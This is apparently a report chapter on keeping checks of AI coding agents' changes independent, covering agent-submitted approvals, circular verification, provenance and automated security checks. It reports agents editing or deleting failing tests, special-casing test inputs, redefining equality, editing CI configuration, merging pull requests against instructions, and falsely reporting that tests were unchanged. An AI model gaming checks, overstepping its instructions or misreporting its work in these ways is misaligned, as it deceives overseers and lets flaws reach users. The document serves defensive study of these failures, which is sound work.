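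The study covers one company, one repository and three engineers, and enforcement ran without interruption for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how common agent-submitted approvals are elsewhere. It does show that a repository can pass this gate 263 times out of 263 while nobody can say who made a quarter of the decisions, and an outsider has no way to rule out the same problem at another company with a perfect record.

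### Circular verification

Automated checks can also fail to be independent of the author. Suppose the web shop has a test that logs in as one customer, requests another customer's orders and checks that the request is refused. The agent's faster download routine lacks the ownership check, so this test fails. The agent could turn the pull request page green by restoring the ownership check, but also by changing the test's expected result, deleting the test, or editing the CI configuration so that the test no longer runs. After any of the last three changes, the green result shows only that the code passes the checks the agent left in place.

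*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) uses the term "circular verification" for cases where a change alters the pipeline that checks it. Changes to a pipeline carry an extra danger because the CI service runs whatever its configuration contains, on machines that may hold deployment passwords. Besides hiding a flaw in the program, as an edited test can, an edited pipeline can itself be an attack, which security specialists call poisoned pipeline execution.

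Agents often change files written in YAML, the format most CI services use for their configuration. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found changes to YAML files in 8,031 of the 33,596 pull requests by agents in the AIDev dataset, though programs also use YAML for many other purposes. Agents also make edits that nobody asked for. OWASP gave no figures for this problem, but in the benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks while still appearing to finish the task.

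Soualhi and Suleiman studied what happens when an agent changes application code and deployment infrastructure in the same pull request. Infrastructure here means CI configuration, container definitions, files that describe servers, and automation scripts. They used 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, all in repositories with more than 100 stars. Most came from AIDev, and the rest came from MOSAIC-3M, a dataset that also includes pull requests by people.

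Only about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests were mixed in this way, and more than 70% of those touched CI files. Because mixed changes tend to be larger, the researchers paired each one with a pull request that changed only application code. Both had to match on agent, type of software, family of programming languages and part of the program's structure, and either both or neither had to change tests. From the remaining candidates, the researchers chose the one whose number of application files was closest to that of the mixed pull request. This produced 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M, plus 79 pairs written by people.

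In AIDev, mixed changes took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, compared with 3.5 hours for the others. After adjustment for size, tests and the repository's popularity, changes that included infrastructure took 3.24 times as long to merge (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 4.12). The multiplier was largest for changes to CI files, at 3.83. The median difference within pairs was about 50 minutes, so the 13-hour gap between the medians does not describe a typical delay. In MOSAIC-3M, there was no detectable effect (multiplier 0.79, interval 0.38 to 1.67).

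The results on review matter more for independence. In the table below, a silent merge is one with no comment or review from anyone other than the author.

| Pull requests | Pairs | Reviewed, application only | Reviewed, mixed | Silent merge, application only | Silent merge, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.5% | 53.1% | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 52.5% | 36.2% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
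| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 72.2% | 73.4% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Agents' changes that touched the pipeline were slightly more likely to be reviewed in one dataset and less likely in the other, where the result for silent merges (those without visible attention from a second person) fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). If maintainers regarded pipeline changes as especially dangerous, both datasets should show a clear rise in reviews. Roughly half of the changes to both the program and its infrastructure merged silently, typically within about half an hour. That works out to about two in every hundred agent pull requests.

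Soualhi and Suleiman also report that among outside contributors without write access, 82.7% of people's pull requests received a review, compared with 63.6% of agents' (adjusted odds ratio 0.36). This conflicts with the finding that reviewers treat agents' and people's changes alike within the same repository. However, Soualhi and Suleiman did not adjust for repository, so the gap may arise because projects that welcome agents review fewer pull requests overall. Their data are also from mid-2025, before the rise in human review of agents' work that Agarwal and colleagues found.

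The study's causal claim is strong for a design that pairs similar changes after the fact. The researchers could not observe how difficult or urgent a task was, or any discussions maintainers may have had by chat or video call. The AIDev sample also lacked nearly all of Claude Code's pull requests. Because the study classified files by name and location, it cannot show whether any pipeline edit weakened a check.

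### How often agents weaken tests

The most direct evidence comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which took existing programming tasks and altered a test so that it contradicted the written description. It told the models not to modify tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. Any pass therefore meant that the model had put passing the test ahead of following its instructions. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9% of the time.

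The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that recognises a test's exact input, or redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeds. These tricks leave the test file untouched, so a reviewer who looks only for edited tests will miss them.

These were models from mid-2025, and newer ones have not clearly improved. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined unearned passes on five benchmark suites and found that deliberate violations generally became more frequent with each release, up to the generation before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. According to the study, the rates partly reflect how many opportunities for violations each task offered. Models also differ widely. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited a loophole, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero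 did so in 13.9% of cases.

Agents' behavior in ordinary work looks much less alarming. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of development. They edited test files in 445 of them, as expected, because the tasks asked for new tests. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version passed the agent's own tests while failing the original ones.

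The largest field study, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), is also partly reassuring. It compared 18,375 merged pull requests involving agents with 95,759 showing no trace of them, in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and at equal size, agents' pull requests added tests more often. Their odds of modifying an existing test were 24 to 30% lower, and their odds of deleting one were 23 to 49% lower. Of the test methods that agents' pull requests modified, 0.79% lost every explicit check of a result, compared with 0.49% in the other pull requests. Most of these cases were in a handful of projects. The researchers conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

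That caution is justified because the study counted only merged changes, so it missed any weakened test that a reviewer rejected. It also could not distinguish a stricter expected value from a looser one, and loosening a value is the easiest way to make a failing test pass. Overall, the evidence suggests that agents seldom tamper with tests when they can solve the task, but do so much more often when they are stuck. Agents can get stuck when a security test blocks an otherwise finished feature.

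An agent that didn't write a change may still fail to notice or report a problem with it. In a staged scenario in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), an engineer's change loosened a failing test so that it accepted 784 as well as the correct answer, 576. One model ran the tests and reported a pass without opening the commit log. A second model took over the session and saw that the test was looser than necessary, but still told the person responsible for the release that nobody had changed the tests. It would have passed the exercise by reporting or undoing the edit.

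Independence is also weak when the agent writes the tests for its own code, even if it doesn't tamper with them. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. If the pull request includes tests for the remaining lines, the agent usually wrote them, and they may repeat its misunderstanding. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that handles incoming mail. The test still passed when the researchers replaced the whole function with a single line returning zero. Agents also rely more on mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 28% of other contributors' in the same repositories. If the web shop's test replaces the account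 system with a mock that always confirms the user is the owner, the test cannot detect a missing ownership check.

### Separate identities and human code owners

Manji first recommends giving each agent its own account, so that the record at least shows when an agent acted. This is not enough on GitHub, because the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. GitHub's own AI reviewer can now also give approvals that count toward the required number. The team therefore needs a rule about whose approval counts. Manji suggests listing only people as code owners and turning on the setting that requires a code owner's approval. Agents can then comment and even approve, but a change can't be merged until someone on the list approves it.

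Separate accounts don't help if an agent can still use a person's login. An agent running on a laptop where a developer is signed in to GitHub can act as that developer. Instructions alone are weak protection. In August 2026, a Bashi agent explicitly told to research and report merged two pull requests anyway. A technical mechanism fully enforced only three of the 45 standing corrections that the team had written for its agents. Approval rights and control of the protection settings must belong to credentials that no agent holds. Bashi AI had not made these changes when the paper was written, so Manji's proposals remain untested there.

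Reviewers don't have time to approve every change. Soualhi and Suleiman propose requiring human approval only for sensitive paths, such as CI configuration and server definitions, and disabling automatic merging there. In their data, 9 to 10% of the agents' pull requests touched infrastructure, with or without application code. At that rate, a team merging 310 agent-written changes a day would have about 30 to review, which is manageable. The list of code owners should also be protected, because an agent could otherwise propose removing an entry and an inattentive approver could accept the change.

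Tests are harder to protect this way. About 60% of the pull requests involving agents in Milanese and colleagues' sample changed test code, so requiring an owner's approval for every test edit would send most pull requests back to the queue. Requiring approval only for deleted tests is more practical because deletions are rarer. The researchers estimate that in a typical repository, 3.7 to 4.6% of agents' pull requests delete an existing test, depending on how the test relates to the rest of the change. The share rises with the size of the pull request, to 12.8% for those of 500 lines that change only tests. A rule about deletions would still not cover edits that loosen the values in a test.

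### Tying the approval to the final revision

GitHub can dismiss an approval whenever a new commit arrives, and can require approval from someone other than the person who pushed last. Dismissal worked at Bashi AI, where GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests after 28 September and reviewers approved 83 of those pull requests again before the merge. But 29 of the dismissals happened only because somebody had updated the branch from the main version. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". A reviewer who has clicked through dozens of harmless re-approvals is less likely to notice when an agent has added something new. Showing the reviewer only what changed since the last approval would help more than just asking them to approve again.

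Even when a reviewer approves the last revision, the code that enters the main version may not be exactly what they approved. Bashi's merge script combined each pull request's commits into a single new commit, with a hash that no reviewer had seen. If the main version has changed since the review, merging produces a combination that nobody reviewed. A merge queue runs the checks on that combination but does not show it to a person. The build may also add libraries that it downloads after the approval.

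### Checks that the agent cannot edit

In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then did worse on legitimate tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and worked well for models that cheat mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop code that recognises a test's input. The paper recommends either measure where feasible. A third measure, aimed at the pressure to cheat, let agents stop and ask for a person. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests from 54% to 9% but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1's.

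A blanket ban on editing tests is impractical, because legitimate code changes often require test changes. If the web shop decides that accountants may download their clients' orders, the test that expects a refusal has to change. The comparison in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* suggests a workable compromise, in which the CI service runs both the old and the new tests against the new code. If an old test fails and its new version passes, the agent has changed what counts as correct behaviour, and the CI service can ask a person about that one difference instead of the whole diff. This doesn't help with behaviour that no old test covered, which is most of the behaviour that agents change in Python code.

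The CI configuration also needs to be independent of the agent whose changes it checks. A team can define its required checks in a separate repository that the agent can read but not write to. However, if the person who maintains that repository runs an agent under their own login, that agent can change the checks.

### Signed provenance

Provenance can extend the chain from the approved revision to the finished product. The best-known specification is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades how well a producer protects its software against tampering. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced that November, added a Source Track for writing, reviewing and managing source code. SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to review all changes to protected branches at Level 4, the highest grade. Level 3 provides strong evidence of which technical controls were in force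 each time a branch changed. Such a record should have exposed the ten seconds in which Bashi's required number of approvals was zero.

An earlier version of the SLSA source requirements defines a trusted person as a human and classes automation with its own identity separately, as a trusted robot. Under that definition an agent cannot be either of the two people, so its change needs agreement from two humans, one of whom might be the developer who assigned the work. The definition is hard to apply because software that checks for Level 4 only checks accounts. For Bashi's 71 merges, it would have found two different accounts belonging to two trusted people.

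A related framework, in-toto, lets whoever performs a step in making the software sign a statement about it, so that a customer can verify who built a program and from which source. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, argues that people read too much into such statements. A valid build record shows where a program came from, but not that a person with authority approved it. Koch proposes limiting what each kind of evidence may prove:

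trusted properties of an item = properties it claims ∩ properties its source is able to establish

A separate list, which the agent cannot edit, defines what each source of evidence can establish. A test run can establish that tests passed on a certain revision but not that a person accepted the change, even if its record includes an acceptance. A requirement is met only when the trusted properties of the passing evidence cover it fully and no evidence on the same point shows a failure. The second condition would have stopped three of the four falsely green merges at Bashi AI, and the first would have stopped the fourth, which had no test result. Koch's model is a design with a reference implementation, and Koch does not claim to have evidence that it makes production software safer.

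The person's approval is again the weak point, because a signature proves only that somebody used a key. If an agent can use the lead's key, it can sign approvals in the lead's name, and they will all verify. A hardware key that its owner must touch for each approval would prevent that, although the owner could still touch it without reading the change.

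## Automated checks that can run on every change

A check that the author can't edit is of little use if the team can't run it on every change. Security teams used to run their heavier tools before a major release, when a scan could take all night and a specialist could spend days sorting the results. A team that merges 310 changes a day needs checks that finish before each change is merged, and it can't have a specialist review every result.

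### What frequent change demands of a check

Ideally, the cost of a check grows with the size of the change, not the size of the program. Suppose scanning a whole program takes one machine 30 minutes. Running that scan on each of Anthropic's 30,000 changes a day would take 15,000 machine-hours, or 625 machines working around the clock. A large company can pay for that, and it is cheaper than paying 1,500 people to read changes full time. But the cost rises with both the size of the program and the number of changes, and coding agents increase both.

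Results also have to arrive within minutes. If a merge queue tests each change on top of the previous one and every test run takes 30 minutes, the queue can merge only 48 changes a day. To merge 310 a day, the team has to test them in batches of about seven, and one failure delays the whole batch.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because most changes are sound. The illustrative team has 310 changes a day, 2% of which carry a security flaw. A scanner that catches half of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound changes would raise about 3 correct alarms a day and 15 false ones. People who learn that five alarms in six are wrong tend to stop reading them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about half the alarms would be correct.

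A check should also give the same result every time it runs on the same revision. Many tests don't, and programmers call these flaky. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that flaky tests cause up to 84% of the cases at Google in which a passing test starts to fail, and 99% at the browser project Chrome. In the paper's own count for JabRef, an open-source reference manager, over 90% of 1,065 test failures were flaky.

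Even rare flakiness causes frequent false failures in a large test suite. If a program has 6,000 tests and each fails wrongly once in 10,000 runs, about 45% of full runs will contain at least one false failure. Teams usually rerun the failed test, which also lets real but intermittent flaws through. For example, a test that correctly fails 60% of the time because two requests sometimes collide has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

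### Static analysis with stored summaries

Static analysis gives repeatable results because it doesn't run the program, but it is hard to make it both fast and thorough. According to a talk summary by @Scale, an engineering conference series, older tools either took hours and needed programmers to annotate their code, or ran quickly and found only trivial errors. Facebook's analyser Infer avoids much of this trade-off by computing and storing a summary of each function.

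1. The tool maps which functions call which.
2. It starts with functions that call no others. For each, it works out a summary of what the function needs from its caller and what it may return or alter.
3. When it reaches a function that calls others, it uses their summaries instead of analysing their code again. If functions call each other in a circle, it repeats the analysis until their summaries stop changing.
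4. It stores all the summaries.
5. When a change arrives, it recomputes the summaries of the edited functions.
6. If a function's new summary matches the old one, its callers need no further work. If the summary differs, the tool reanalyses the callers, then their callers, and stops wherever the summaries no longer change.
7. It compares the resulting warnings with those for the version before the change and reports only the new ones.

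Suppose that in the web shop, `find_order` returns nothing when an order number doesn't exist, and `write_row` crashes when it receives nothing. The tool has stored these facts in its summaries of the two functions. When it analyses `build_file`, which passes the result of `find_order` to `write_row`, it can report a possible crash without reanalysing either function. If an agent later rewrites `find_order` to run faster and it can still return nothing, its summary stays the same, so the tool reanalyses only that function.

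The amount of analysis therefore usually grows with the size of the change, but a one-line edit to a widely called function can alter its summary and require much of the program to be reanalyzed. At Facebook, Infer took 15 minutes on average to process a change, compared with more than an hour for some whole apps.

Many of the bugs a team most wants to catch involve more than one function, and a scanner that doesn't follow calls between functions would miss them. In the encryption library OpenSSL, Infer found code that used a result that could be missing. The missing value originated several calls deeper, and Infer's explanation of how it got there ran to 61 steps. A reviewer who sees only a diff is unlikely to trace that. When Facebook examined its bug fixes in 2017, more than half of the fixes for security issues involved more than one function. The same was true of fixes for data races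 (two parts of a program using the same data at once) and missing values.

### Warnings at review time and overnight

Facebook first ran Infer once a night over its entire Android code. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. The team then had Infer comment on each change during review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%. When Facebook released Infer as open source, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80%.

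The analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same in both arrangements. Developers said that a report about old code made them drop their current task and recall another, and that it often went to someone who had never worked on that code. A comment on a change reaches the person who just wrote it, while they are already discussing it.

This was not a controlled comparison. The overnight list was short and covered code already in use, so developers may have had good reason to think some of the problems were harmless. But that would hardly explain a jump from almost zero to 70%. The benefit may be smaller when agents write the fixes, because an agent can work through a list of old problems without interrupting a developer, although each fix still needs review.

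For security, Facebook built a separate tool called Zoncolan. It uses taint analysis, which follows data from places an outsider controls, such as a web form, to places where it could do harm, such as a database command. Zoncolan could process more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes on one 24-core server, and Facebook ran it on every change. The most reliable types of warning appeared as automatic comments on the change. Less certain ones went to the security engineer on duty, who could block the change. Security engineers worked through the rest later, from a list produced by scans of the whole codebase. Only about a third of the warning types were precise enough to use at review time.

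Over six months, Zoncolan stopped 211 severe issues at review time and found 122 in code that Facebook had already merged. Facebook calculated that the tool detected 43.3% of its severe security bugs, more than manual security reviews or outside researchers did. About 80% of Zoncolan's reports led to action. Facebook knew of only about 11 bugs that Zoncolan missed, but this count is limited to flaws that Zoncolan had rules for and that somebody found another way.

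Facebook's own engineers built these tools and reported the results. The company had an unusually large codebase in a language it controlled, which justified a dedicated team of analysis experts. A small company that installs a ready-made scanner should expect weaker results, but it can still sort warnings as Facebook did and let only the most reliable types block a merge.

### Choosing which tests to run

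Tests that follow every path through a large program take too long to run on every change. A team can use a dependency map to select only the tests that use the changed code, directly or through other code. But when a change touches a widely used library, those may still be most of the tests.

Facebook therefore trained a model on past changes and test results to predict which tests a new change was likely to break. According to *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025), the model's inputs include each test's past failures, how often the files in the change are modified, how many people have edited them, and how far those files are from the test on the dependency map. Facebook's *Predictive test selection* reports that the system caught more than 99.9% of faulty changes before other engineers encountered them, while running only a third of the tests that depended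 on the changed code. The cost of the testing machines fell by half.

The same system caught just over 95% of individual test failures. It can catch a higher share of faulty changes because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to stop it. If the system picked each failing test with an independent probability of 95%, it would catch 95% of the changes that break one test, 99.75% of those that break two, and 99.99% of those that break three.

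This matters for security because a missing permission check may break only the one test that covers it. For such a change, the 95% figure is more relevant than the 99.9% figure, and even 95% may be too high. Security tests tend to fail rarely, so a model that relies on past failures may rank them low. Jungwirth and colleagues point out that failure frequency cannot identify a test that is about to fail for the first time. The simplest fix is to run the security tests on every change and use the model only to select from the rest.

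Many teams don't have years of test results to train a model on. Jungwirth and colleagues trained one on version history instead, reasoning that developers who change a piece of code often change its tests in the same commit. They tested it on three large projects, including one at BMW with about 6,000 tests. The model scored 0.88 on a measure of how early failing tests are run, where values close to 1 are best, and nearly matched models trained on real failures. If only one of 6,000 tests were going to fail, a score of 0.88 would mean finding it after about 720 tests.

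Unrelated edits affect this method, though flaky results don't. The researchers examined 50 commits from each project and judged that only about 5% had poorly related code and tests or mixed many topics. Agents could raise that share if they edit unrelated tests, as OWASP warns they do.

Test selection methods can only choose from tests that already exist. Language models can write more tests, but a team has to filter them. Bhati describes a system at Meta that recommends a generated test only if it passes automatic checks. In a trial on Instagram's code, 75% of the generated tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that existing tests had missed. Across Meta's test-writing events, engineers accepted 73% of the recommendations.

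Keeping only the tests that pass can hide existing security flaws. If the web shop's download already leaks other customers' orders, the filter will discard a test that correctly expects a refusal, because it fails, and keep one that expects the leak. Generated tests filtered this way are good at detecting later changes in behaviour, but they can't show that the present behaviour is safe.

### Fuzzing code that has just changed

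A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that crash it. Most modern fuzzers start from a few valid inputs, alter them at random, and then do the same to any altered input that reaches new parts of the program. Developers often add sanitizers, which stop the program when it misuses memory, even if it would otherwise have kept running. A fuzzer reports each crash with the input that caused it, so false alarms are rare.

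Recent changes are a good place to look for bugs. Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, analysed some 23,000 bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and found that 77% came from changes to code that had previously worked. For a newly added project, OSS-Fuzz typically reported two or three bugs a day at first, then settled at three or four a week. New changes kept adding bugs; otherwise the rate should have kept falling as the fuzzer worked through the old ones. The chance that a reported bug came from an identifiable change rose from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred.

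However, Zhu and Böhme consider it impractical to fuzz each commit thoroughly on its own. A full day of fuzzing for each of 310 daily changes would keep 310 machines permanently busy. Their fuzzer tests the current version, with all its recent commits, and focuses on code that has changed recently or often. One continuous run serves every change, so the computing time doesn't depend on how many there are. But the results usually arrive after the merge, and somebody has to work out which change introduced the bug.

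A short fuzzing run can still act as a gate. In *Shifting Fuzzing Left in Software Workflows*, Wolff, Shariffdeen and colleagues tested six fuzzers on bugs introduced by code changes. The fuzzers found up to half of the bugs within five minutes, and about 60% within the time developers would accept in a CI pipeline. Fuzzing 310 changes a day for five minutes each takes only about 26 machine-hours.

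The remaining 40 to 50% are the harder bugs, which require an unusual sequence of inputs or lie deep in the program. Results also depended on how long a fuzzer took to build and analyse the program, and on the quality of its starting examples. Because fuzzing is random, two runs on the same revision can give different results. Five minutes without a crash is weak evidence that the code has no bugs, though a crash is strong evidence of one. A team can save each input that caused a crash as an ordinary test, so that the crash is repeatable.

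Language models may make short fuzzing runs more effective. One prototype reads a commit message and writes inputs to test the change. Across 72 commits to programs such as PHP, it found as many bugs in under two minutes, on average, as a leading fuzzer found in 24 hours. It worked even without seeing the code, as long as the message described what the change was for. But coding agents usually write their own commit messages, and if a message leaves out a side effect, the prototype is unlikely to test for it.

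Running a fuzzer for longer doesn't help with bugs that never cause a crash. Wolff and colleagues surveyed 44 practitioners, and 39 considered it important to test whether software does what it should, more than for any other property. Fuzzers offer little help with this. If the web shop sends one customer another customer's orders, the program doesn't crash, so the fuzzer doesn't detect the bug.

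### Rerunning proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every input of a given size, not just the particular inputs a test tries. Amazon used proofs for s2n, its implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Part of s2n computes an HMAC, a short value that lets the receiver of a message detect tampering. Testing this code with every possible secret key would take longer than the age of the universe, so the engineers proved it correct for all keys of the sizes they checked.

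For the proof, the engineers wrote a specification of HMAC that closely resembles the published standard, but in a mathematical language. A tool then runs the C code with symbols in place of the key and the message, which produces a formula for the output. An automatic solver searches for any values that would make this formula differ from the specification. The proof succeeds if there are none; otherwise, the engineers get an example that they can trace through the code.

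Amazon added this to its CI service in November 2016, so the proof ran on every pull request and a failure counted like a failed test. Each run covered 108 combinations of six hash functions, three key sizes and six message sizes, and took about ten minutes. Checking every possible message length, up to 16,000 bytes, would have taken too long, so the engineers picked lengths that exercised every branch of the code. They acknowledged that this fell short of a full proof.

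Over the first year or so, the service reran the proofs 956 times, and engineers had to update them by hand only three times. Edits inside a function rarely break a proof of this type, because the solver can usually show that the new code still matches the specification. Proofs break when a change alters a function's inputs or the data structures the specification refers to. An engineer then has to describe the new structure and adjust the specification.

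Later figures from Amazon are less favourable but still manageable. *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto* (Peng, 2024) describes a larger encryption library in which every change must pass all the proofs before it is merged. Running all the proofs takes 30 minutes, and about 16 of 616 pull requests in 2023 required repairs to them. At that rate, a team making 310 changes a day would have to repair proofs for about eight of them, and few companies have the staff for that. Writing the proofs also takes months of engineering. Two of the original s2n proofs took about three months each, and a third, for the exchange that opens a TLS connection, took eight.

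AI systems could reduce this work. Peng's slides list language models, with a question mark, next to the figures on proof maintenance. Proofs suit AI authors because a program checks every step, whoever wrote them. An agent's faulty repair fails the check and blocks the merge, so a weak model wastes time but doesn't make the code less safe. This holds only if the agent can't change what it has to prove. Otherwise, it could make a broken proof pass by weakening the specification or adding a convenient assumption, much as it could edit a failing test. A team that lets agents repair proofs therefore needs a person to approve changes to the specifications and assumptions, which are much shorter than the code.

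Amazon's engineers also guarded against proofs that pass for the wrong reason. They kept a set of deliberately broken versions of s2n, including one with a bug that the proof work had uncovered, and checked that the proofs failed on each one. The same precaution works for ordinary tests.

A proof's main limit is that it covers only the property someone wrote down. The HMAC proof assumes that the underlying hash functions are correct. It shows that the code computes the right answer, but not that the code does nothing else. If a change added a field to s2n's data that kept a copy of a secret key, the answer would still be right and the proof could still pass. Galois, which worked with Amazon on these proofs, recommends using proofs selectively. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) presents proof as one tool alongside testing, code audits and fuzzing, for the parts of a system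 where it will have the most effect. Encryption is an ideal case because published standards define the correct answer, whereas no standard defines who may download an order from the web shop.

### Secrets and dependencies

Two narrower scans are practical for any team. A secret scanner searches a change for passwords and access keys, mostly by looking for their characteristic formats. It reads only the changed lines, so it finishes in seconds. It works best before the code leaves the developer's machine. Once a key reaches a shared repository, someone may already have copied it, so the team has to replace it. The scan does not detect code that fetches a password while the program is running and sends it elsewhere, as in the prompt injection example with the installation script.

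A dependency scanner compares the libraries a program uses with the vulnerabilities known at the time of the scan. Mandl and Mandl cite research showing that models sometimes invent package names when they write code. An attacker can publish a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent and wait for an agent to install it. The scanner would miss this package because a new package has no known vulnerabilities. Requiring a person to approve every package the program has not used before would catch it, and few changes would need approval because most don't add a new package.

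In 2026, GitHub extended its automatic security checks to coding agents made by other companies. According to Bhati, an agent's change can go through a scan for secrets, a check against known vulnerabilities and GitHub's static analyser CodeQL before the pull request is final. GitHub says the same checks on its own agent have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since 2025. That figure comes from the vendor and is hard to interpret without knowing how many changes the checks covered or how many flaws they missed. Running the checks this early gives the agent a chance to fix a problem before a reviewer spends time on it.

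### A route without an ownership check

Suppose the web shop's agent solves the problem of long order histories by preparing the file in the background and giving the customer a link to collect it. This needs a new route, meaning a pattern of web address together with the code that answers it. The agent writes:

```python
@route("/downloads/<file_id>")
@login_required
def fetch_download(file_id):
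    record = downloads.find(file_id)
    return send_file(record.path)
```

The code requires a login but lacks the ownership check, because it never compares `record.customer_id` with the customer who is logged in.

A generic scanner will probably pass this code. Taint analysis follows `file_id` from the web address to the database, where the lookup treats it purely as a value, so an attacker can't use it to insert a command. The route also requires a login. The shop may well have an identical-looking route, `/guides/<file_id>`, that correctly lets any customer read the product manuals. The order route is a serious vulnerability only because order files are private, and nothing in the code shows that they are. A scanner that flagged every route of this shape would raise a false alarm for each harmless one.

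The other methods don't do much better. A fuzzer that guesses a valid number receives a file, and because nothing crashes, it reports no problem. A proof that each file contains exactly the orders listed in its record would still succeed. The existing tests cover only the old routes, and a model that selects tests has no history for the new route.

The team can solve this by writing down the missing fact, for example as a project-specific rule. The team creates a function, `find_for_customer`, that takes the logged-in customer and a file number and returns nothing if the file belongs to someone else. It then adds a static analyser rule that only the module containing this function may call `downloads.find` directly. The agent's route breaks this rule, and the analyser can report it within seconds, with the same result every time. False alarms should be few, though the team will need an exception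 for any tool that lets support staff open customers' files.

The rule does not cover a route that queries the database in some other way, or one that calls `find_for_customer` with a customer number taken from the web address instead of the login. Taint analysis can catch some of these cases if the team marks order files as private data and tells the tool that they may reach a customer only after an ownership check. The tool can then follow a file through several functions.

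A test can catch the flaw without analysing the code at all:

1. Create two customers, Anna and Ben, and give Ben one record of every private type.
2. Get the complete list of routes from the application itself.
3. For every route that takes a record number, log in as Anna and request Ben's record.
4. Fail unless the application refuses or the route is on a short list of public routes.

Because the test gets its list of routes from the application, it covers the agent's new route from the first run. If the shop has 400 such routes and each request takes 50 milliseconds, the test adds 20 seconds. The team should run it on every change, whatever the selection model predicts. The team should also remove an ownership check from an existing route to confirm that the test fails. The list of public routes needs a human code owner, since adding a line to it is the easiest way for an agent to make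 the test pass.

This test checks whether one customer can access another's data, so it won't detect a junior employee's ability to download files that only their company's accountant should see. It also needs extra work for routes that take the record number from a form instead of the URL.

Both the rule and the test only work if somebody has thought of the problem. To find such problems when designing Zoncolan, Facebook's security engineers went through the company's past severe bugs and asked how static analysis could have caught each one. Facebook gave new rules to security engineers first, and applied them to developers' changes only once they were precise enough. Many of the old bugs needed no rule because a newer language or framework had made them impossible. The web shop could do the same by making `find_for_customer` the only way to read an order file.

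The times below come from the systems described above where figures exist. The times for secret scans, dependency scans, project rules and the ownership test are rough estimates.

| Method | Time per change | What a pass establishes | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis with summaries | About 15 minutes (Infer) | The tool found no new instance of the flaws it has rules for | Rules about who may see what, unless the team writes them down |
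| Selected tests | Varies; a third of the dependent tests at Facebook | The selected tests pass on this revision | Behaviour without a test, and failing tests that the model skips |
| Short fuzzing run | 5 minutes or more | No crash on the inputs tried | 40–50% of the bugs in one comparison, and any flaw that doesn't cause a crash |
| Repeated proof | 10 minutes (HMAC in s2n) to 30 minutes (Amazon's larger library) | The code meets the written specification, for the sizes checked | Anything the specification omits or assumes |
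| Secret scan | Seconds | No text in a known secret format | Code that fetches and sends a secret while running |
| Dependency scan | Seconds to minutes | No listed vulnerability in the libraries as of that day | New malicious packages and undiscovered flaws |
| Project-specific rule | Seconds | No direct use of the forbidden function | Other ways of reaching the same data |
| Ownership test over all routes | Under a minute | One customer could not fetch another's test records | Permissions within a company, and routes that the test can't call |

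## AI systems as security reviewers

The web shop's static analyser would pass the unprotected download route because nobody had written a rule that order files are private. An AI reviewer might catch the flaw without such a rule. A language model can infer from the names and the neighbouring code that each file belongs to one customer, then detect that the new route never checks whose file it sends. Several studies in 2026 measured how often AI reviewers find flaws like this in real changes.

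### From diff to verdict

Most AI reviewers go through similar steps.

1. Read the change and the code around it. At Airbnb, as Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri explain in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), the reviewing agent starts from the diff and can then open files, list directories and search for file names, for up to 60 rounds. In the web shop, it might open the older order routes for comparison.
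2. Propose possible flaws. Anthropic runs several agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. One might suggest that any logged-in customer can fetch anyone's file.
3. Try to confirm each suggestion against what the code actually does. If `downloads.find` already refused to return other customers' files, the reviewer should drop the suggestion.
4. Remove duplicates and rank the remaining findings by severity.
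5. Comment on the pull request, block it or approve it.

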